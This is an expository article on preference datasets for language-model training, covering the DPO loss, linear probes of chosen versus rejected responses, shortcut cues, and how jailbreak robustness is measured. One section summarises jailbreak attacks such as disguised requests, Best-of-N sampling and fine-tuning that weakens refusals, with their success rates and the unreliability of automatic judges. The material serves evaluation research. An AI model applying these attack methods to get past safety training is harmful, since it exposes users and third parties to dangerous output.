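# Measuring the quality of preference datasets and what it says about robustness

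## What is a preference dataset, and how does a model learn from it?

A large language model first learns to predict text, then learns from examples of good answers how to follow instructions. Preference training usually comes next. It uses a preference dataset, which is a collection of a few hundred to a few hundred thousand preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled better (the chosen response) and one labelled worse (the rejected response). Developers use these datasets to make models more helpful and to make them refuse dangerous requests.

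Training costs money and its results are hard to predict, so researchers have looked for ways to measure preference pairs beforehand. Most of these measures capture how far apart the two responses in a pair are. It is much less clear whether that distance is related to how well the trained model resists misuse.

### What the pairs contain

A safety pair might begin with a harmful prompt like the example in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), in which a factory owner asks how to dump industrial wastewater into a river without anyone finding out. The chosen response might decline, explain that the dumping is illegal and suggest a licensed treatment company, while the rejected response might start to describe ways of hiding it. Helpfulness pairs are usually tamer. For example, a user might ask how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. One response gives a time in minutes and mentions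 cold water afterwards, and the other says that it depends on taste. Unlike the wastewater responses, these both try to answer the question and differ only in how well they do so. The responses in both examples are made up.

"Chosen" means better than the alternative, so a chosen response can still be bad. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reprints some chosen texts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of 160,800 training pairs from the AI company Anthropic. In one, the assistant is asked for a school prank and suggests tricking a gullible person into handing over a wallet or phone.

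The responses can be written by models or by people. According to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a model with 52 billion parameters wrote the responses in HH-RLHF, while crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmless of two. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, all the responses are Reddit comments written by people, and one comment is preferred to another if it collected more votes without having been visible for longer. A developer can also generate both responses with the model that is about to be trained, which makes them on-policy data.

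Other models can also write the responses and label them. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic pairs and a 32-billion-parameter model labelled them. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 used no judge for part of their data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of the pairs, the chosen response comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, so the label records which model wrote each response. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report bases this method on the idea that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either.

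Choices like these affect any later measurement because they partly determine how far apart the two responses in a pair are. To make the responses differ, Ji and colleagues had a model write one response and then ten candidates for the second. They kept the three candidates least similar to the first response, threw out garbled text and drew the second response from what remained.

Ties are another example. In MultiPref, a dataset where two experts and two crowdworkers label each pair, *ResponseRank* (2025) counts 26% of the labels as ties and drops them from both training and testing. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) also keeps only pairs for which its labelling rules give a strict preference. Dropping ties tends to remove the hardest cases, where the two responses overlap most, before any measurements are made.

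### From labels to a loss

To learn from a comparison, a training method needs some link between the quality of two responses and the chance that a person prefers one of them. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

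where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%.

The older way to use this model has two steps. Developers train a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. A penalty of strength β keeps the language model close to the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model is unnecessary. The penalised problem has an exact solution. Write π₀ for the reference model and π* for the best possible trained model:

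π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too long to compute. Solving for the reward, however, gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. With π for the model in training, y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, what remains is the implicit margin:

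m = β · { log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] }.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises the loss −log σ(m), averaged over the dataset. The margin m is β times how much more the trained model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. Because the loss depends only on this difference, the margin can grow while the probability of the chosen response falls, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

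The gradient of the loss, the quantity that sets each training step, is

−β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)].

The bracket sets the direction: chosen response up, rejected response down. The factor σ(−m) sets how much a pair counts.

| Implicit margin m | Weight σ(−m) | Loss −log σ(m) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

A pair at m = 4 has about one twenty-eighth of the weight it had at m = 0. Training therefore focuses on pairs the model still gets wrong, including any with a mistaken label, more than on those it already separates. The weighting seems to be needed, because the model's output could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without it.

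Small changes in the probabilities of tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce a large margin. If β is 0.1, m = 2 requires the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one to grow by a factor of exp(20), or nearly 500 million. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if the whole change fell on a chosen response of 200 tokens, each token would need to become only about 10% more likely.

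A small loss also does not guarantee that the model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if m reaches βc, where c is the log of how many times more probable the rejected response is than the chosen one under the reference model. With β = 0.1 and c = 30, m must reach 3, and by then the pair's weight has fallen below 0.05.

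The same paper derives the ideal margin m for a dataset that records how raters split. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen response, the ideal margin is log[α/(1 − α)], or about 1.1 when three raters in four agree. With only one label per pair, the loss treats that label as unanimous, so no finite margin minimizes it. DPO then can't distinguish a close call from an obvious one by their labels.

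### Embeddings, and three things called a margin

In DPO, the implicit margin m determines each pair's weight. At the start of training the model is a copy of its reference, so m is zero and the weight is 0.5 for every pair, clean or confused. The margin therefore can't distinguish between pairs before training, and any forecast made then has to use something else.

An embedding is the vector of internal activations that a model uses to represent a text. It has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and its values depend on the model, the layer and which tokens the researcher reads. Texts with similar content usually have embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Subtracting the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen response gives the pair's difference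 vector.

In the common design, described by Rafailov and colleagues, a reward model is a language model with a linear layer added on top of its final layer to output a single number. If h is the embedding from the final layer and w is the linear layer's weight vector, the reward is w·h plus a constant. The reward margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, or w·(h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are their embeddings. This equals the component of the difference vector along w, times the length of w. Two responses can therefore be far apart in embedding space and have almost no reward margin, if they differ in directions that barely affect the reward.

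Researchers also use "margin" to mean an embedding's distance from the boundary of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from embeddings. The three quantities are easy to confuse, and they have different units.

| Quantity | What it measures | What it depends on | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | Score of chosen minus score of rejected | A separate reward model | Available |
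| Implicit margin | Shift towards the chosen response since the start, times β | The model in training and its reference | Zero for every pair |
| Distance from a probe's boundary | How far an embedding or difference vector lies from the dividing surface | The embedding model and the probe | Available |

### What robustness means

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give a harmful response that it was trained not to give. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, formalise it as a transformation in which the attacker rewrites a harmful request that the model would refuse, perhaps as a role-play or a coding task. A human or automatic judge then checks the response against the original request, since the rewritten one may look unrelated. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful response, so a lower rate is safer.

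That share depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, count a request as a success if any of a fixed number of attempts works. For Vicuna, an early open model, undisguised harmful requests had an ASR of 58% with five attempts and 98% with eighty. ASR figures based on different numbers of attempts are therefore not comparable.

A model that refuses plain harmful requests can still be vulnerable to adversarial prompts, and its vulnerability varies so much between attacks that a claim of robustness to jailbreaks means little unless it names the attack. When Luo and Han tested GPT-4o, now an old model, with 36 attempts per request, plain requests succeeded 8% of the time, while SeqBreak, an attack that disguises the request, succeeded 98% of the time. Attacks that rely on a fixed fictional persona never succeeded against GPT-4o.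 Xu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller model whose developers used DPO among other methods, against 13 attacks and found success rates from 11% to 97%.

Another kind of robustness is resistance to later fine-tuning. Anyone who can train a model further can weaken its refusals, as *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) illustrates, and then needs no clever prompt. Xu and colleagues' tests, like most jailbreak benchmarks, exclude such attackers, so a low attack success rate (ASR) on them is no evidence of how well a model resists fine-tuning.

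### Can the judges be trusted?

People rarely read the thousands of responses behind an ASR figure. Other language models do the judging, and reports of their accuracy conflict.

Some checks look reassuring. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, agreed with human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses. In all five errors, the classifier called a safe response harmful. In the validation for the DPO attack, GPT-5-mini agreed with two annotators on 82% and 81% of 288 outputs, while the annotators agreed with each other on only 76%. Part of the problem is evidently that people differ about what counts as harmful.

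The measured attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the judge. Xu and colleagues compared each judge's ASR with the ASR based on human judgments. The gap was 0.34 percentage points for a slow judge made of several cooperating models, 8.33 for Llama Guard, and 11.66 for a model prompted for a yes or no. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, reports that agreement varies with the model under test and that Llama Guard marks many harmless answers as unsafe.

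*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst result for automatic judges, using 6,642 human labels of responses to attacks. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four well-known judges did little better than chance. This conflicts less with the high figures than it seems to, because the annotators saw only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the easy cases, mostly outright refusals, so the result is a poor estimate of a judge's overall accuracy.

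It does bear directly on ASR, though, because ASR counts flagged responses. People found only 1,437 of the 6,642, or 22%, to be harmful. False alarms inflate ASR most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N sampling can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. Even if every response were harmless, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand would report about ten successes on average. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. Adding more judges may not help much, since judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

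Training on a different preference dataset changes how a model phrases its answers, and judges are sensitive to phrasing. Two datasets could therefore produce models with different attack success rates (ASRs) even if the models' responses are equally harmful. A gap of a few points is weak evidence of a real difference unless people have checked a sample of the responses, though larger gaps deserve more trust.

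Most of the experiments on preference data use open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to train many times on different sets of pairs. Researchers can therefore test the central question of whether measuring the pairs before training can predict if a model will refuse plain harmful requests, resist jailbreaks, or keep refusing after further training.

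## How is the separability of chosen and rejected responses measured?

A preference dataset is separable if a simple rule can distinguish its chosen responses from its rejected ones. Researchers usually look for such a rule by training a linear probe on the embeddings of the responses, then measuring its accuracy on a balanced set of new responses. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance, while 100% means that a flat boundary separates all the chosen responses in that set from the rejected ones.

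The result also depends on how the researcher built and tested the probe. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) first reported 84.5% for a probe on HH-RLHF and later corrected the figure to 61.5% for the same kind of probe on the same dataset.

### Building a probe

Measuring separability starts with choosing a model to supply the embeddings. If the goal is to forecast training, the natural candidate is the model that the developer is about to train. The choice often makes only a small difference. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, probed three open models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters before and after preference training, and accuracy mostly changed by less than 3 percentage points. But on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from diverse populations, the average chosen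 and rejected embeddings were clearly separated in a pretrained Llama 3.2 1B, and much of that gap was gone after preference training. Low measured separability can therefore come from the embedding model instead of the data.

Accuracy also depends on which layer is probed. In Qwen 3 0.6B, it rose steeply through the early layers, peaked around layer 15 of 28, and then levelled off or dipped. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest using layers between half and two-thirds of the way through the model if there is no spare data for choosing one. Other researchers probe every layer and report the highest accuracy. If they use the same held-out responses to choose the layer and measure its accuracy, the reported figure is slightly too high, because the best of thirty noisy results is partly luck.

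Each layer produces one vector per token, so the researcher has to reduce a response's vectors to one, usually by taking the last or the average. Galatolo and Beloucif found that this choice made no difference, as long as the average covered only the response. When they averaged over the prompt as well, the chosen and rejected groups became indistinguishable, presumably because both responses in a pair share the prompt. The last token works because these models process text from left to right, so its vector can reflect everything before it. This also makes the prompt's last token useless, since its vector is the same whichever response follows.

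The probe itself is usually a logistic regression. It estimates the probability that a response with embedding h is a chosen one as

p = σ(w·h + b).

Training adjusts the weight vector w and the constant b to minimise the log loss, which is −log p for a chosen response and −log(1 − p) for a rejected one. If the embedding has 2,048 coordinates, w has 2,048 weights. With fewer training responses than weights, a linear boundary can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. Researchers limit this by penalising large weights or by first reducing the number of embedding coordinates. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which does not study preference data, rescales each coordinate, keeps the 16 directions with the most variance and fits a logistic regression to those.

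The test has to use prompts that were not used to train the probe. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been tested on once. Both responses to a prompt should stay in the same part. The rescaling and the choice of directions should also use only the training parts.

Accuracy is the share of test cases that the probe gets right. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly drawn chosen response scores higher than a randomly drawn rejected one, so it does not depend on a cut-off. It is 0.5 for a probe that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Log loss also reflects the probe's confidence. A probe that always assigns a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and a confident mistake raises the loss much more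 than a hesitant one. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss to measure separability, and a lower loss means that the groups are easier to separate.

### Single responses and difference vectors

The probe described so far classifies one response at a time. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, instead classify difference vectors. If they always subtracted the rejected embedding from the chosen one, every example would have the same label, and a classifier could score 100% by always predicting that label. To balance the classes, they add the negative of each difference vector, −Δ for each Δ, and give it the opposite label.

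A vector and its copy together contribute this loss:

−log σ(w·Δ + b) − log σ(w·Δ − b).

For any w, the sum is smallest at b = 0, where it equals −2 log σ(w·Δ). Apart from the factor of 2, this is the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward of w·h. A difference probe is therefore a reward model with a frozen language model and a trained final linear layer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes reward-model training as logistic regression on differences in reward. The mirrored copies add no information, and Kirin gets the same kind of probe without them by leaving out b.

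Kirin points out that a difference probe also gives each response its own score, because w·Δ equals w·h⁺ − w·h⁻. Both designs look for a direction w. Their results usually differ because one probe is tested on labeling single responses, while the difference probe is tested on picking the better of two responses to the same prompt.

Suppose that a probe's score for a response is the sum of a prompt offset, a quality term and noise. The offset is the same for both responses to a prompt but varies between prompts, perhaps by topic. The quality term is +1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The offset and the noise are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5 respectively.

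A single response's score averages +1 if the response was chosen and −1 if it was rejected, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 0.5²), or about 3.04. The best cut-off is zero, and a chosen response scores above it with probability Φ(1/3.04), or about 63%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score removes the offset they share. The difference averages 2, with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, so it is positive with probability Φ(2/0.71), or about 99.8%.

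Both calculations use the same data and the same direction, yet one study could correctly report that these responses are barely separable and another that they are almost perfectly separable. Figures from the two designs can't be compared directly, and converting one into the other requires knowing the size of the offset. If the offset were zero, single-response accuracy would be 97.7%, while paired accuracy would still be 99.8%.

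The gap is smaller in HH-RLHF. Kirin trained probes on 32,000 of the dataset's pairs and tested them on 8,000 others, using Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. This model runs the same stack of layers four times for each token.

| Training data | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single responses | Label a single response | 54.9% |
| Single responses | Pick the better of a pair | 60.8% |
| Difference vectors | Pick the better of a pair | 61.5% |

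Changing the test added about 6 points, while changing the training data added less than 1, which could be due to chance. Galatolo and Beloucif also trained a probe on single responses and tested it on pairs, and its accuracy was 5 to 15 points lower when it labeled responses one at a time.

The training data may matter more when labels are unreliable. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compared training reward models on pairs of responses with training them to classify single responses. Pairwise training did better with high-quality labels, but classification was more robust as the error rate rose.

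### How test data leaks into training

With paired data, it is easy to accidentally test a probe on its own training examples. In the first version of the study, Kirin split difference vectors and their mirrored copies into training and test sets without keeping each pair together, so the training set contained the exact negatives of test vectors. A probe that gets Δ right automatically gets −Δ right too, and this produced the 84.5%.

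The single-response probe erred in the opposite direction, with an accuracy of 21.75%, far below chance. For 74% of the test responses, the training set contained the other response to the same conversation, with the opposite label. The probe had learned to recognise the conversation and tended to give the test response its partner's label. Kirin at first took the low accuracy as evidence that the model represents preference only as a comparison. When Kirin kept both responses in each pair on the same side of the train-test split, the probe scored above chance.

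In the second version, the software cut off everything after 384 tokens, but the two texts in an HH-RLHF pair differ only in the final response. As a result, 649 of the 8,000 test pairs consisted of two identical texts. Their difference vectors were zero, and the scoring rule counted every one as an error. Keeping the end of the text and giving half credit for ties raised accuracy by four to five points.

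A network that reads two responses in order also needs to be checked for position bias. One of Kirin's networks picked the chosen response 94.9% of the time when that response always came first, and 19.2% when it always came second. Averaging the network's scores over both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%.

### Measures that need no trained probe

The simplest alternative to a probe is the distance between the average chosen embedding and the average rejected one. The raw distance is hard to interpret because models use very different scales. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports an average variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. Cohen's d corrects for scale by dividing the gap between two averages by the standard deviation within the groups. In the worked example, d for single responses is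 2/3.04, or about 0.66.

Another option is to project the embeddings onto a line, draw a histogram for each group and measure the area the histograms share. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) uses the line through the two groups' averages. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d determines the overlap and the best possible accuracy and AUROC on that line.

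| Cohen's d | Shared area | Best accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 54% | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 66% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 32% | 84% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 13% | 93% | 0.98 |

These relations hold along a single line and can mislead badly in thousands of dimensions. Galatolo and Beloucif report values of d between 2.63 and 3.75 for whole embeddings and compare them with the conventional threshold of 0.8 for a large effect. On a line, such values would allow an accuracy of 91% to 97%, but their probes reached about 80% at most, even when choosing within pairs.

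Chance may explain much of this. If 250 chosen and 250 rejected embeddings were drawn from the same distribution, with 2,048 independent coordinates that each have a standard deviation of 1, the two groups' averages would typically differ by about 0.09 in each coordinate. Over all 2,048 coordinates, those differences would add up to a distance of about 4 between the averages.

A permutation test deals with this problem by shuffling the labels many times and checking how often the shuffled gap is as large as the real one. Galatolo and Beloucif ran such a test on the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two whole distributions. They found a significant difference in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama 3.2 on UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from 17 models. Groups can differ significantly and still be hard to separate. With 1,000 responses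 in each group, a d of 0.2 on a line would be highly significant, but the best possible accuracy in telling the groups apart would be 54%.

Cosine similarity is a rougher check. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) takes 100 chosen and 100 rejected responses from UltraFeedback and compares similarity within each group to similarity between the two groups, at five layers of Llama 3 8B. Responses drawn at random mostly answer different prompts, so these similarities reflect topic as well as quality.

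Researchers also plot embeddings along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Clear clusters are good evidence of separation, but their absence is weak evidence of overlap, because the method ignores the labels and quality may account for only a little of the variation. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, saw true and false statements separate along the first two components when the statements shared a template and a topic. When they took embeddings from the last word of each statement instead of the punctuation after it, the plots sometimes grouped statements by that word, so those ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Preference data varies much more in subject and form than these statements do. In Galatolo and Beloucif's plots, chosen and rejected responses mostly overlapped even where their averages were distinct.

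Some measures have narrower uses. The CHES score compares the two responses within a pair to predict likelihood displacement. Bhattacharyya distance and cluster indices mostly measure how well models separate safe prompts from harmful ones.

### When the mean difference misses the separation

A measure along the line between the averages can miss separation in another direction. Suppose the embedding in the worked example has two coordinates. The first is the old score, made up of prompt offset, quality and noise, and the second is the prompt offset alone. The averages of the two groups differ only in the first coordinate, so the mean-difference direction uses only that coordinate and reaches 63% accuracy on single responses. The second coordinate carries no information about quality, but subtracting it from the first removes the offset and raises accuracy to 97.7%.

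Linear discriminant analysis finds this direction with a formula:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean chosen and rejected embeddings, and Σ is the within-group covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. In the example, Σ has the rows (9.25, 9) and (9, 9), and the mean difference is (2, 0). The formula gives (8, −8), which is proportional to the first coordinate minus the second. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the corrected direction matches the mean difference if both groups have the same covariance and vary equally in all directions.

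Real embeddings have thousands of coordinates. With fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated Σ has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker add a constant λ to each entry on its diagonal:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

A very large λ gives the mean difference, and a smaller one makes more use of the covariance. They tried 13 values of λ and the mean difference on truthfulness and sentiment, using three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The mean difference had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89 on held-out texts. The best corrected directions, with λ close to the average variance per coordinate, reached 0.96 to 0.98. The gap may differ for preference pairs, but a mean-difference measure can clearly make well-separated groups look mixed.

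The correction relies on correlations that may not hold in other data, so Marks and Tegmark use it only when the test data resembles the training data. They found that probes based on the plain mean difference generalised as well as other kinds, and that the directions from these probes had more influence on the model's output. However, the corrected direction or a logistic regression is better for measuring how separable one particular dataset is.

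### How separable are real datasets?

Galatolo and Beloucif wanted to save on human labelling. They trained a probe on 500 labelled pairs and then used it to label up to 50,000 more for preference training. Its accuracy on held-out pairs depended mainly on the dataset. These are the percentages for the pretrained models:

| Dataset | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 77.7 | 79.0 | 75.3 |
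| UltraFeedback | 62.6 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 58.2 | 61.5 | 57.7 |

The HH-RLHF figures look poor, but people agree on only about 63% of those pairs. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that the probe is close to the limit set by human consistency. The actual limit is probably higher. If every annotator gives the "true" label 75.5% of the time, two annotators agree 63% of the time, but a perfect probe would match 75.5% of the labels. The limit falls to 63% only in the extreme case where people are unanimous about a quarter of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Kirin reached about 65% with small nonlinear networks, so at least a small improvement was possible.

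A linear probe can also miss separation that a more flexible classifier would find. Galatolo and Beloucif fine-tuned Qwen 3 0.6B as a classifier on the same 500 labels, and it scored 85.5% on Nectar, 10 points above the probe. It did worse than the probe on the other two datasets, perhaps because 500 labels are too few to train so many weights well. When asked directly which response was better, the model scored about 50% on all three datasets, so its embeddings contained information about preference that was not reflected in its answers.

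The models might have seen the datasets, including the labels, during pretraining. To check for memorised labels, Galatolo and Beloucif probed Llama 2, released in July 2023, on Nectar, released that November. Accuracy was 78.3%, about the same as for the newer models, so memorised Nectar labels can't explain that result. The signal could still be length or style rather than quality, and only controls for these shortcuts can show which.

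Sinha and colleagues report much higher figures for UltraFeedback. They probed three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with 10,000 pairs, before and after training with six preference methods. KTO, one of the six, learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. At the best layer, accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Before training | After DPO | After KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
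| SmolLM3-3B | 76.6% | 76.7% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.4% | 80.3% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.0% | 84.7% | 97.0% |

DPO lowered separability in two of the models, although it trains models to tell chosen from rejected responses. A model can evidently change its output probabilities without making the labels easier to read from its embeddings. The large gain from KTO is harder to interpret because the data may have changed along with the model. Sinha and colleagues took the pairs from the "corresponding" version of UltraFeedback, which for KTO may mean the version that lists responses individually.

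Even before training, Sinha and colleagues' accuracies are 14 to 29 points above Galatolo and Beloucif's for the same dataset. More training data, different versions of UltraFeedback and the choice of the best layer could each account for part of the gap. Leakage could also contribute, because Sinha and colleagues do not mention keeping each difference vector and its mirrored copy in the same fold. If they divided the vectors at random, about four in five test vectors had their exact negative in the training data. Until someone repeats the measurement with each pair kept in one fold, Galatolo and Beloucif's lower figures are the safer guide to how separable UltraFeedback is.

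## Does a probe detect better answers or only different ones?

High probe accuracy shows that a dataset's chosen and rejected responses differ, but not that they differ in quality. Suppose two models each wrote one response to every prompt, and one model's response was chosen 90% of the time. A probe that detects only which model wrote each response would score 90%.

Length, formatting and tone can act as shortcuts in the same way. *DynaCF* (2026) adds confident wording and template-like phrases to the surface cues that mislead reward models. A difference probe is a small reward model, so the same cues can mislead it.

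### How authors give away the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much a single habit reveals when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Let p⁺ be the share of the chosen author's responses that contain bullet points, and p⁻ the share for the rejected author. A simple rule picks the response with bullet points, and tosses a coin if both or neither have them. If the two authors write independently, the rule's accuracy is

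p⁺(1 − p⁻) + ½[p⁺p⁻ + (1 − p⁺)(1 − p⁻)] = ½ + ½(p⁺ − p⁻).

If one author writes the chosen responses and uses bullet points in 80% of them, and another writes the rejected responses and uses them in 30%, a probe can identify the chosen response in 75% of pairs from bullet points alone. Collecting more pairs from the same two authors doesn't help, because the gap between their habits stays the same.

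Weak cues also add up. A majority vote among nine independent cues, each right 60% of the time, is right 73% of the time, and a linear probe can weigh hundreds of cues at once.

A shortcut may not show up in results averaged over all topics. Suppose the chosen author uses headings in 80% of maths answers and 20% of other answers, while the rejected author does the opposite. If half the prompts are about maths, headings predict the label no better than chance overall. But treating headings as a sign of a chosen answer in maths, and of a rejected answer elsewhere, gives the correct label 80% of the time. A model that can recognise maths can use both rules, so checks for shortcuts need to test each topic separately.

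Mixing the authors weakens the cue. If the author who likes bullet points wrote the chosen response in a share q of the pairs, the gap is multiplied by 2q − 1. Bullet points would then score 70% when q is 90%, and 50% when q is 50%. This assumes that bullet points are unrelated to quality. As Curci and colleagues note, if better models also tend to write longer answers, length still predicts the label however many authors there are.

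The 125,000 Olmo 3 pairs labelled by which model wrote each response are the extreme case. Length probably predicts the label there too, since *Olmo 3* notes that larger models write longer responses. The larger model also usually writes the better response, so accuracy on these pairs alone can't show whether a probe detects quality or authorship. Authorship is a less likely explanation for the probe results on HH-RLHF, where the same model wrote both responses.

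The trained model can pick up the same shortcuts. Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B and generated new responses with two models at a time, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. Training on the original data, which used responses from many models and a judge to compare them, raised OLMo 2 1B's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on the two-model versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average, even though models generally fitted such data more easily, with larger implicit margins. Using responses from more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested.

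Training can still work when one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model paired with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter one. The trained model improved about as much as it did when both solutions in each pair came from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 and were labelled by whether the final answer was correct.

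### Controls, and what each one rules out

Researchers met this problem before preference training took its current form. In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues showed that a classifier that saw only the hypothesis could get about two-thirds of the answers right on a popular dataset, compared with one-third for guessing. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording. A year later, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for probes. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe does nearly as well on arbitrary labels as on real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence of what the embeddings represent.

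The controls for preference data follow the same logic.

| Control | What it can rule out | What could still explain high accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | Leakage and lucky choices of layer | Any real difference between the groups |
| Train a probe on length or vocabulary alone | That cue, if the probe scores near chance | Other cues |
| Match the lengths | Length | Format, tone, author |
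| Hide the prompt | Reliance on the response alone, if accuracy drops sharply | Shortcuts that depend on the topic |
| Split by prompt | Recognition of prompts from training | Habits that recur across prompts |
| Test on other authors | Recognition of particular authors | Habits that better authors share |

Shuffling every label independently would have hidden the leak in Kirin's first study, because a difference vector and its mirrored copy would no longer have had opposite labels. Swapping chosen and rejected within whole pairs keeps those labels opposite, so a leaky test still scores far above chance on meaningless labels. If the researcher also chooses the layer again for each shuffle, the result shows how much of the reported accuracy comes from picking the best of many layers.

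A vocabulary-only probe is harder to interpret than a length-only one, because words carry content as well as style. In a safety dataset, "I can't help with that" may be what makes the chosen response better. A low score is good evidence that word choice doesn't explain the result, but a high score doesn't show whether the probe detects better answers or only different ones. Length matching has a similar drawback, since some longer answers are better because they are more complete.

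To hide the prompt, the researcher has to run the model again on the response alone. Leaving the prompt's tokens out of the average isn't enough, because the embeddings of the response tokens already reflect the prompt. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that embeddings of the whole conversation predicted preference labels no better than embeddings of the responses alone. This result looks suspicious, since whether an answer is right depends on the question. But responses often repeat the details of a request, so Movva and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have added little information.

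Testing on other authors is the most direct check for author leakage, and it doesn't always need a second dataset. In the example with the 90% author, the researcher could score the probe only on the other 10% of pairs. A probe that recognises only the author would get all of them wrong. This check is impossible with fixed authors, because the dataset has no exceptions to test.

Failure on a second dataset does not prove that a probe relies on a shortcut, because annotators disagree about which answers are better. Movva and colleagues found that the annotators of HH-RLHF preferred responses that deflected violent or illegal requests, while users of LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, tended to vote against refusals. A probe that accurately reflected one group's preferences could therefore fail on the other's.

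### A probe that passed most of the usual checks

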